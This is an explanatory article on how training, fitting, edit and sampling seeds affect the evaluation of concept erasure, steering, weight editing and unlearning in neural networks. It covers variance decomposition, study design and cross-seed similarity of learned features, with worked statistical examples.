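# How random seeds affect concept editing, erasure, steering and unlearning in neural networks

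## Random seeds, trained models and what an edit claims

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. It then runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, often many thousands of times. After training, engineers can still remove a concept from the network, push its behaviour in a chosen direction, overwrite a fact, or make it act as if it had never been trained on certain data.

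Suppose a team trains a language model, erases the concept of gender from it and reports success because a test no longer detects gender in the model and the model still writes well. Someone else then trains a model with the same design and data but a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Should they expect the erasure to work as well on the new model?

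If they copy the team's edit into the new model number for number, they should expect it to fail, mostly for geometric reasons. If they rerun the team's procedure to find gender afresh in the new model, they have a decent chance of success, but they can't estimate that chance from the team's result, because a result from one model doesn't show how much results vary between models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation for one kind of edit. They trained image classifiers from 75 different seeds and ran each method for forgetting a class of images ten times on every classifier. For most methods, the results varied more between classifiers than between repeated runs on the same classifier.

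### Inside a trained network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To make a prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, one list per token, called the residual stream, runs through the whole stack. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it, so the list after layer ten is the starting list plus everything the first ten layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on network internals, describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information.

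A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, typically thousands. A direction is an arrow in that space, and many concepts seem to lie along such arrows. For example, the further an activation reaches along the arrow for gender, the more strongly the text marks someone as female. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

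To find the arrow, researchers often fit a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. They collect activations for sentences about women and sentences about men, then fit the probe to find the weighted sum of the entries that best separates the two groups. The weights in that sum are the concept direction. With only two entries, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 1) then scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the probe labels it "female" if 2.6 is above its threshold.

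If a second network trained with another seed came out identical except that the two entries had swapped places, the same sentence would give (1, 3). The old direction would score it 3.0, and the equivalent direction would be (0.8, 0.6). Nothing in training favours one order over the other. Real runs differ by far more than a swap. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, so a network could rotate all its representations and still compute the same thing. A direction copied from one run therefore may not correspond to anything in particular in a run that began from different random weights. The problem is milder for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent start with the same coordinates.

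A successful probe shows that an observer can read a concept from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles for inferring mechanisms. It recommends removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as predicted. Edits remove or alter information in this way, so scientists use them to test mechanisms even when they don't want to change a model's behaviour.

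### Erasing, steering, editing, unlearning

*Concept erasure* changes activations or weights so that nobody can read a chosen concept from the network, or so that the network can no longer use it. A common version finds the concept's direction with a probe and removes each activation's component along that direction. In work on image generators, the term is used more loosely to mean that the model should stop drawing a certain celebrity or cartoon character, even if the concept can still be read from the network.

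*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The user adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at some layer, and scales the vector to make its effect stronger or weaker. To get the vector, one usually averages the activations on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour.

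*Weight editing* changes selected weights directly, most often to replace one stored fact with another. ROME, a well-known method that Barez and colleagues describe, first searches for the layer whose activations do most to restore a particular answer, then slightly changes one weight matrix in that layer.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it acts as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this exactly, but it usually takes too much compute. Practical methods therefore approximate retraining, and their developers have to check by experiment how close the approximation is.

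Erasure, unlearning, steering and weight editing overlap, because the first two are goals and the other two are methods. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues present as their main example of concept erasure, works by rewriting weights. "Edit" can mean any of the four where the difference does not matter.

### Where randomness enters

A computer's random numbers only look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a seed labels a whole set of random draws. Such draws happen at four points between an untrained network and a published result about an edit.

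The *training seed* is the seed of the run that produced the model. It sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. For a language model, it can also change what each example contains. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small language models, of 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the original. Their software shuffled the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so no two runs saw exactly the same sequences. The runs mostly ended with similar test scores, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. All of these were pretraining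 runs, the long first stage of training on general text. A fine-tuning run also has a training seed, but it inherits its starting weights, so its seed determines less.

The *fitting seed* is the random seed for the tool that finds the concept. It determines which example sentences go into a probe or steering vector, and the starting values of the tool's own weights if it has any. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler parts, is itself the product of a full training run, including a random start. Barez and colleagues list stability across seeds and data splits among what a probing study should report.

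The *edit seed* is the random seed used by the procedure that changes the model. Most unlearning methods briefly train the model further, using their own random batches. Some methods involve no randomness, and Lanyon and colleagues warn that these can mislead. Running one twice on the same model gives the same output, which looks like perfect stability but doesn't show how the method will perform on another model.

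The *sampling seed* controls the randomness when a trained model generates output. A language model usually draws each token at random from a list of probabilities, and an image generator starts from random noise. *CE-SDWV* (2025), a method for erasing concepts from image generators, sets the seed before each sample so that the noise is the same every time and images from before and after the edit can be compared directly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows pairs of images from the original and edited generators, each pair made with the same prompt and seed, so any difference within a pair comes from the edit. These comparisons don't show what the edit would do to a generator from another training run.

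Papers use "the seed" for each of these, and sometimes a single number controls several at once. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods on face classifiers over ten seeds. When they had a small image network forget a few randomly chosen faces, one method left its accuracy on those faces an average of 49 percentage points below that of a retrained network, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Each seed set the initial weights, the data order, the choice of faces to forget and the random steps of the unlearning, and Andreou and colleagues note that the spread mixes all of these. There were also fewer than twenty images to forget, so a single image changed the accuracy by more than five points. Their software can vary the stages separately, but they left that for later work. A single run is therefore a poor guide to this method, but these results can't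 be used to tell which source of randomness caused the spread.

### How far a claim reaches

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows a distinction from the human sciences between describing an individual case and drawing general conclusions from a sample. Research on edits does both, often in the same paragraph. It helps to split the general conclusions further, because they call for different experiments. A statement about an edit can have any of four scopes:

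1. *This checkpoint*, meaning the saved weights of one run at one moment. "After our edit, a linear probe can no longer find gender in this model." To support it, the team should refit the probe on fresh data and, if the claim covers the procedure and not just one saved result, repeat the edit with other edit seeds. Claims about output need many samples. A second training run is unnecessary.
2. *This training recipe*. "Models with this architecture, trained on this data in this way, lose gender under our edit." This needs several training runs that differ in their seed, with the tool fitted and the edit applied anew on each.
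3. *The editing method*. "Our method removes gender from language models and does less damage than its rivals." Here the team needs several runs of several recipes, with the rival methods applied to the same models.
4. *How networks represent the concept*. "Language models hold gender along a single direction." Besides many runs and recipes, this takes more than one kind of tool, since the single direction may be an artefact of a tool that can only find single directions.

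A company that edits and ships a single model needs only the checkpoint claim. Its customers have no interest in what the edit would have done under another seed, and money spent on retraining would be better spent on testing the model they will use. The company needs more than the checkpoint claim when it retrains and assumes that the earlier edit will work again, or when it publishes the method for others.

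Scientific claims are usually broader than this, but the evidence for them often comes from a single model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to study how training produces behaviour, observe that most analysis of circuits (groups of components that together carry out some task) looks at one model, often at one checkpoint. They give the example of the claim "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", which may be true of one network but is the wrong level of description for a theory if another seed puts that function elsewhere. They also note that averaging over seeds treats the details of each seed as noise. That is right for a claim about a training recipe, but wrong for the company above, which is about to ship a model with those details.

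A finding about a training recipe can hold across seeds in one respect and fail in another. Trott studied attention heads, the transformer parts that move information between tokens, that attend to the immediately preceding token. In nine seeds at each of four model sizes, these heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar split for heads that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word. Across seeds of a 14-million-parameter model, the skill developed similarly, but the layer containing the key heads varied. In these networks, an edit aimed at a fixed layer, such as layer 3, would work differently from one that first searches for the right heads. These models are small, and larger ones may vary more or less across seeds.

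This kind of overreach is easy to miss because the experiment itself may be excellent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) scores interpretability papers on a ladder from observation through intervention to counterfactuals, and records a gap wherever a claim is on a higher rung than the method supports. A careful intervention on one checkpoint can have no gap on that ladder and still provide no evidence that the result would hold in a model from another training run.

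*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) introduces a way to make two language models, with seven and eight billion weights, forget facts about invented authors. It repeats the edit with three seeds per model, each with its own sampling seed. On one model, the overlap between its answers and the forgotten ones was very steady, at 0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the paper concludes that the behaviour is "a property of the method". But every repeat started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of each model, so the repeats support a claim about two checkpoints. Testing two different models gives the wider claim some support. Another fine-tuning run might still have given a different figure, and the results of Lanyon and colleagues on image classifiers are a reason to check.

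Cost explains much of this. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large language model twice, let alone ten times, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they lacked the computing power to go further. Fine-tuning is much cheaper. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on the same set of invented authors in about ten minutes. A study that makes a model forget what it learned in fine-tuning could therefore repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds at little expense. All those models would still come from a single pretraining run, though, so the study could not show that its claim holds for other pretraining runs.

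## How to tell variation between models from variation between edits

Suppose a team fine-tunes several models from different training seeds, edits each one several times, and scores every edit. Some of the variation in the scores comes from the models and some from the random steps of the edit. More edits will average out the edit's randomness, which usually takes little compute, but only more training runs can average out the differences between models. Lanyon and colleagues give formulas for the size of each part and for how many training runs and edits to do.

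### Two variances that add up

Take one score, such as accuracy on a class of images that the model should have forgotten. Each model has its own long-run average, which is the score the team would get by averaging endlessly many edits of that model. A single score is then the sum of three terms:

score = overall mean + model's deviation + edit's deviation

All edits of a model share that model's deviation, while the edit's deviation is new each time and averages zero within each model. The two deviations are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If T (for training) is the variance of the model's deviation and E is the variance of the edit's deviation, the total variance is T + E.

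Now average the scores of I models with J edits each. The average contains I separate model deviations and I × J separate edit deviations. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, so:

variance of the average = T / I + E / (I × J) = (T + E / J) / I

J divides only E because all edits of one model share the same model deviation, and averaging over those edits doesn't change it. With a single model, the variance never falls below T, however many edits the team runs.

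The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is T / (T + E), the share of the total variance that comes from the training seed. It is 0 if an edit gives the same average result on every model, and 1 if repeated edits of one model always agree but models differ.

For example, let the training standard deviation be 4 points and the edit standard deviation 3. Then T is 16, E is 9, and the ICC is 16/25 = 0.64. The standard error is the typical distance between a study's average and the true mean for the recipe:

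| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 10 edits | 4.1 |
| 1 model, 1,000 edits | 4.0 |
| 5 models, 2 edits each | 2.0 |
| 10 models, 1 edit each | 1.6 |

A team with one model and ten edits could not estimate the 4.1. It would calculate its standard error from the spread of its ten scores and get about 3/√10 = 0.95, which is correct for a claim about the checkpoint but less than a quarter of the real error for a claim about the recipe.

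The variance within each row of the table gives an estimate of E. The variance of the row averages gives an estimate of T + E/J, because each average still contains some edit noise, so subtracting E/J leaves an estimate of T. This requires at least two edits per model. In the example, editing ten models once each gives the most precise average, but it can't show how much of the variation comes from the models.

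Lanyon and colleagues also give every edit in the table its own seed. If a team reused edit seeds 1 to 10 on every model, one seed's unlucky choice of batches could shift the results for all the models in the same direction, and adding more models would not average out that shift.

### Dividing a budget

The best number of edits per model depends on the ICC and on the cost of training. If the ICC is at least 0.5 and training a model costs no more than an edit, the best design is one edit per model and as many models as the budget allows. With a lower ICC or more expensive training, it can pay to edit each model several times, and training usually costs far more than an edit. To find the best number, multiply the variance of the average by the cost of the study. I cancels, and the product is smallest when

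J = √( (1 − ICC) / ICC × training cost / edit cost )

Lanyon and colleagues round this up to a whole number. In the example, if training a model takes 16 times as much compute as an edit, J is 3. With enough compute for 190 edits, the team can train ten models and edit each three times, for a standard error of 1.4. Eleven models edited once each would give 1.5, and seven models edited ten times each would give 1.6. The exact split matters little as long as there are several models. With only one model, the team could run 174 edits, but the standard error would be 4.0.

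The same formulas give the study size needed for a chosen precision. To estimate the recipe's mean to within 2 points with 95% confidence, the team needs 25 models edited once each, or 19 edited three times each. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many models.

A team rarely knows T and E beforehand, so it needs a pilot study to estimate them. Estimates for one editing method or score may be wrong for another. The intervals also assume roughly bell-shaped results. Lanyon and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for accuracies near 0 or 100%, where a successful forgetting method should end up. They suggest intervals designed for proportions instead.

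### How little three or four models can show

Researchers often use three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, then repeated the run with two more fine-tuning seeds. On the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7, so the recipe could be fairly steady or very unstable.

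The table below shows standard 95% intervals for different numbers of runs, supposing that the standard deviation came out at 4.4 each time.

| Training runs | Interval for the mean | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 10.9 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 4 | ± 7.0 | 2.5 to 16.4 |
| 10 | ± 3.1 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 25 | ± 1.8 | 3.4 to 6.1 |

Even these figures assume a bell-shaped distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got two runs near 76 and one at 68.7, and they suspect that a run occasionally fails rather than that the results scatter evenly. A mean and a standard deviation describe that pattern badly, so a study with three or four models should report every result.

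Comparing two recipes takes even more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, their largest, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They could not run that many in either case, but the runs they did repeat overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

Large effects need far fewer seeds. The same kind of fine-tuning cut the model's written reasoning from a median of about 1,010 words to about 150, with lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words across the three seeds. In percentage terms, the length varied at least as much as the accuracy, but the variation was small compared with the reduction. A team therefore has to compare the noise with the effect separately for every score it reports.

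### Resampling models and test items together

The formula for T and E leaves out the test items, which are also a sample. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and proposed a method, the multi-bootstrap, that covers both models and items. A bootstrap imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Here the data form a table with one row per test item and one column per model, and the method works like this:

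1. Draw 25 models from the 25 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some models appear twice or more, others not at all.
2. Draw the test items in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the error from models and items together.

If each model has several runs nested inside it, such as several edits, the procedure averages over those first.

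The paired version suits edits because each draw keeps a model's scores before and after the edit together. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 before an edit and 30, 49 and 71 after it. The models differ by up to 40 points before the edit, but their scores drop by 10, 11 and 9, so the edit's effect is quite steady. The unpaired version draws the two groups of models separately and would largely miss this steadiness. It is for comparisons without natural pairs, such as those between two architectures. If only one copy of a rival model exists, Sellam and colleagues advise treating its score as fixed and making no claim about how much it would vary.

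Ignoring either source of variation can change a conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, using as the p-value the share of resamples in which the difference was reversed. It was 0.132 when they resampled both models and test items, 0.005 when they resampled only models, and 0.053 when they resampled only items. The test covered only 60 occupations, so resampling only the models would have made an inconclusive result look strong.

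The method's mathematical guarantee holds only when there are many models and many items. With three models, resampling can produce only ten different selections, and one draw in nine consists of the same model three times. Resampling also cannot reveal a kind of failure that none of the three models had.

### One test set or the whole distribution

Part of what looks like variation between models can come from the test set. Two classifiers that are equally good overall may get different images wrong, so one may score higher on a particular test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage hardly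 carried over to new images.

Test-set variance is how much scores differ between runs on one fixed set of items. Distribution-wise variance is how much they would differ on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, and it measures real differences in quality. Jordan estimates it by subtracting from the test-set variance the part that would arise if each run made its errors independently from item to item. That part is the sum of e(1 − e) over all items, divided by n², where e is the share of runs that get an item wrong and n is the number of items. Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) removes a small bias. For the image classifier, the standard deviation was about 0.15 points on the test set and 0.033 over the distribution.

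Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each size, all runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Standard deviation over the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Real differences between models account for about 7% of the variance in BERT-Base's scores and 86% in BERT-Large's. A larger test set would therefore remove most of the spread in BERT-Base but little of it in BERT-Large. Before concluding that an edit depends on the training seed, a team should check how many test items were used to compute the score. The face experiment described earlier had fewer than twenty images to forget, so much of its spread could come from the small sample rather than from differences between models.

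Edited models may, however, differ more than their ordinary accuracy suggests, because an edit often puts a network into states that did not occur in training. Jordan found that real differences between runs grow when test data differ from training data. Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs had a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan tested only unedited networks, so applying this result to edited ones is a guess.

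Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, account for real differences between runs when comparing two methods by adding each method's seed variance to the usual squared standard error. If each method has a seed standard deviation of 1 point and the study trains one model per method, seeds alone contribute an error of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.4 points. A lead of 1 point is then doubtful however large the test set is. But the 1-point figure comes from medical imaging studies with only 16 to 188 test cases. By Jordan's argument, some of that variation would disappear with more cases, and Sanchez and colleagues also expect it to shrink.

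Some earlier studies attributed the differences between training runs to the initial weights, and others to the order of the data. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that neither has a special role, because changing a single bit in the initial weights made runs diverge as much as changing every random choice. Jordan replicated this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Training amplifies tiny differences of any kind, so fixing the data order while varying the initial weights may remove little or none of the variation.

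Even a fixed seed may not reproduce a model, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Lanyon and colleagues did not control this source of variation. Their split is still valid, since T covers everything that differs between training runs and E covers everything that differs between edits, whatever the cause. But a team that wants others to check its edit should publish the weights as well as the seed.

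### Controls have seeds too

Many studies compare an edit with a random control of the same size. For example, if removing three chosen attention heads destroys a skill, removing three random heads from the same layers should damage it much less. A separate seed determines which random heads are removed.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used such controls when looking for heads that continue a repeated pattern. The language model Pythia 1B got 4.05% of the test sequences right before any edit. With one control seed, removing random heads raised this to 36.05%. With eight more sets of random heads, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further tests found no consistent explanation for the jump. In another model, OLMo 1B, nine control seeds all gave between 0.75% and 1.95%, so a single seed would have been enough for that model.

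Xu recommends at least five control seeds when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and accepts one when the effect is small. Accepting one is risky because at least one of the eight extra controls in Pythia 1B scored below the unedited model, and a researcher who drew it first would have seen no sign of the 36%. Removing heads from a trained model takes little compute, so studies should routinely use several control seeds. The same goes for erasure studies that use a random subspace of matched size as the control.

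Xu ran all these controls on a single checkpoint per model, so they support claims about those checkpoints only.

### Run-to-run noise as a yardstick

Repeated training runs can also help gauge the size of a change inside a network. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used them this way for fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used sparse autoencoders to list pairs of features that tend to be active together, one from an earlier layer of a small language model and one from a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the number of pairs that appear in only one model's list, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both lists.

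Fine-tuning on example answers moved the model 0.057 to 0.062 away from its starting point. Two runs of the same recipe with different fine-tuning seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. The distance between repeats was thus more than half the apparent effect of fine-tuning, though the effect was still clearly outside the range of the repeats. Training on preferences between answers gave distances at the edge of that range, and a light form of reinforcement learning gave distances inside it.

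For the example-answer recipe, the average distance from the starting model was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between repeats. Chen and colleagues nevertheless decline to convert this into a tiny p-value. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, the starting model would be like one more repeat. With k repeats, each of the k + 1 models would then be equally likely to be the furthest from the others, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1) without further assumptions. That limit is 0.2 for four repeats, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 repeats. Chen and colleagues later ran 20, and all of them were further from the starting model than from one another.

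Comparing two training recipes takes fewer runs. Four runs trained on example answers and four trained on preferences moved by amounts that did not overlap between the two groups. There are 70 ways to split eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest movements in one group, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

The hardware used for measurement can also add noise. Recalculating the list for the same model on another type of graphics processor changed it about as much as a new seed did. Chen and colleagues first reported that longer preference training had a larger effect, but withdrew this claim after recalculating all the lists on one type of processor.

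A researcher could measure an edit in the same way, by asking whether it changes a model more than a new training seed would. But a change smaller than the run-to-run noise can still be real. Suppose an edit lowers the score of each of 20 models by 2 points, and the models' scores differ from one another by 5 points. The edit's effect is small relative to the differences between models, but a paired comparison of each model before and after the edit will detect it easily. Chen and colleagues report the reinforcement learning result as a failure to detect a change, because all the runs might share a shift that a comparison with run-to-run noise can't detect.

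## Which learned features recur in independently trained networks

An edit that targets a neuron or direction in one network can carry over to a network from another training run only if the second network has a counterpart. *Convergent learning*, also called universality, is the degree to which independently trained networks learn the same features. Estimates range from almost none to nearly complete, largely because some studies compare single neurons while others compare groups of neurons, whole layers or algorithms. Nearly all the networks in this section were trained from random initial weights, so the results concern seeds for full training runs, not fine-tuning.

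### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting each from different random weights. The four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran all four on the same photographs and compared neurons by correlation, which is 1 if two neurons' activations always rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

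Some neurons in one network correlated almost perfectly with a neuron in the same layer of another network, while others had no good partner. The share of neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. An edit to a single neuron would therefore usually have an approximate counterpart in the other network if the neuron were in the first layer, but rarely if it were in the fourth.

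Some matches became much worse when each neuron had to be paired with a different neuron in the other network. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons for faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an unrelated partner.

They also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, using an average of 4.7 neurons gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, using 2.5 neurons gave 0.392, compared with 0.372. This suggests that small groups of neurons in the two networks span similar subspaces, where a group's subspace is everything that weighted sums of its neurons can express. For example, one network might have neurons for two unrelated features, *a* and *b*, and the other for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.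 Both pairs span the same subspace, but zeroing either neuron in the second network would damage both features.

In the third to fifth layers, even unrestricted sums predicted poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting had failed.

### A strict test for shared subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of a shared subspace into an exact test. They represent each neuron as a vector of its activations on many inputs. Two groups of neurons, one from each network, match if every neuron in either group lies close to the span of the other group, meaning at a distance of at most a fraction ε of the neuron's length. An algorithm starts with both whole layers and deletes neurons that fail the test until none fail. The similarity score is the share of neurons left.

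Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several designs on standard image collections. In deep networks, the similarity score was almost zero for most convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output if the networks were accurate. Even in these layers, they found few small matching groups, so the similarity was between whole layers.

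Two networks can score zero and still have much in common. If 80% of each neuron's squared length lies in the other network's span, 20% is unexplained. The test allows an unexplained share of up to ε², so at ε = 0.3 (a limit of 9%) every neuron fails and the score is 0, while at ε = 0.5 (a limit of 25%) every neuron passes and the score is 1. Wang and colleagues ask whether their result means that the networks learn different representations or that subspace matching is the wrong measure. Either way, the result is discouraging for edits to a small group of neurons, because the other network rarely has a small group that could take its place.

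### Canonical correlation and CKA

Two other measures compare whole layers without an all-or-nothing test for each neuron. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

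ρ₁ = max over w and s of ⟨Xw, Ys⟩ / (‖Xw‖ ‖Ys‖)

CCA then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The average of these correlations is a common similarity score. The score stays the same under any invertible linear change to a layer, including rotation and stretching, because new weights in the sums can undo the change.

This flexibility is also a weakness. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that no measure with this property can give a meaningful result when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, weighted sums of the neurons can usually produce any list of 1,000 values, so almost any two networks would seem to match perfectly. They proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

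CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An equivalent form, which *RL's Razor* (2025) uses in a study of forgetting, first builds the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K measures how similar two inputs look to the first network. CKA then compares the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Rotating X does not change the table XXᵀ, so it does not change CKA. If Q is a rotation, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

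A high CKA score does not show that a concept lies along the same direction in two networks. For example, networks A and B might each have a layer with two neurons, compared on four sentences that cover every combination of two genders and two tenses. In A, the first neuron encodes gender as +2 or −2 and the second encodes tense as +1 or −1. B has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so its first neuron encodes tense and its second encodes gender. The CKA between the two layers is exactly 1, but zeroing the first neuron, which erases gender from A, removes tense from B and leaves gender untouched. A later section covers attempts to estimate such a rotation and undo it.

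CKA can also stay high when one network lacks a concept that the other encodes. Suppose each network has two neurons. The first varies between +10 and −10 in the same way in both networks. The second varies between +1 and −1, but it encodes gender in A and something unrelated in B. CKA is 0.9999 because large variations dominate the score, while the average canonical correlation is only 0.5 because CCA counts both directions equally. CKA can also be the lower of the two scores. If B encodes the same gender and tense as A in the first example, but with gender at a tenth of its size in A, every canonical correlation is 1 while CKA falls to 0.28.

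Measures of representation similarity often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their initial weights learn similar representations, according to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). Readers can therefore learn little from a similarity score unless they know which measure produced it.

### Universal neurons in language models

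*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on neurons in language models. The study used five pretraining runs each of the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For every neuron in one run, it identified the neuron in each of the other four runs whose activations were most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens.

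Among tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well with a given neuron by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after scrambling each layer with a random matrix. This acts roughly like a rotation and removes any special role of single neurons. A neuron's *excess correlation* is its highest correlation in each of the other runs, averaged over those runs, minus the same average after scrambling. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

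In the medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small model and 1.26% in Pythia 160M, a model from another family. The threshold is arbitrary, so these figures are not the exact share of neurons that are shared. Still, a neuron chosen for editing without regard to universality probably has no close single-neuron counterpart in another run.

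The few universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, to the position in the text, to negation or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and second most strongly to tokens starting with it. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and be inactive most of the time. The matching neuron in the other network is usually at a similar depth.

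Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in all five medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens become common after the middle of the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such sets outnumber them. This pattern does not depend on matching single neurons across models.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five training runs of GPT-2 small. They measured activations on 5 million tokens after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

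| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons appear in the first quarter of training, and over 80% are still universal at the next checkpoint. The count depends more on the threshold than on the amount of training. These percentages cannot be compared directly with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues count a neuron separately for each pair of models, while Gurnee and colleagues average its matches over all four partner models.

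Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all universal neurons to zero. This changed the models' predictions considerably, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the models learn. However, the control is hard to interpret. They describe it as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total, and a model could hardly lose that many with so little effect. They probably removed fewer, but they don't state how many. A better control would also match the size of the neurons' weights, since universal neurons tend to have large ones. The experiment supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't show precisely how much more they matter than other neurons.

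### Stable training and two outliers

The PolyPythias models include ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and named entities, to checkpoints from every run. Probe accuracy changed over training in nearly the same way across seeds, so the information was about equally easy to read in each run. This doesn't show that the information was in the same place, because each run had its own probes.

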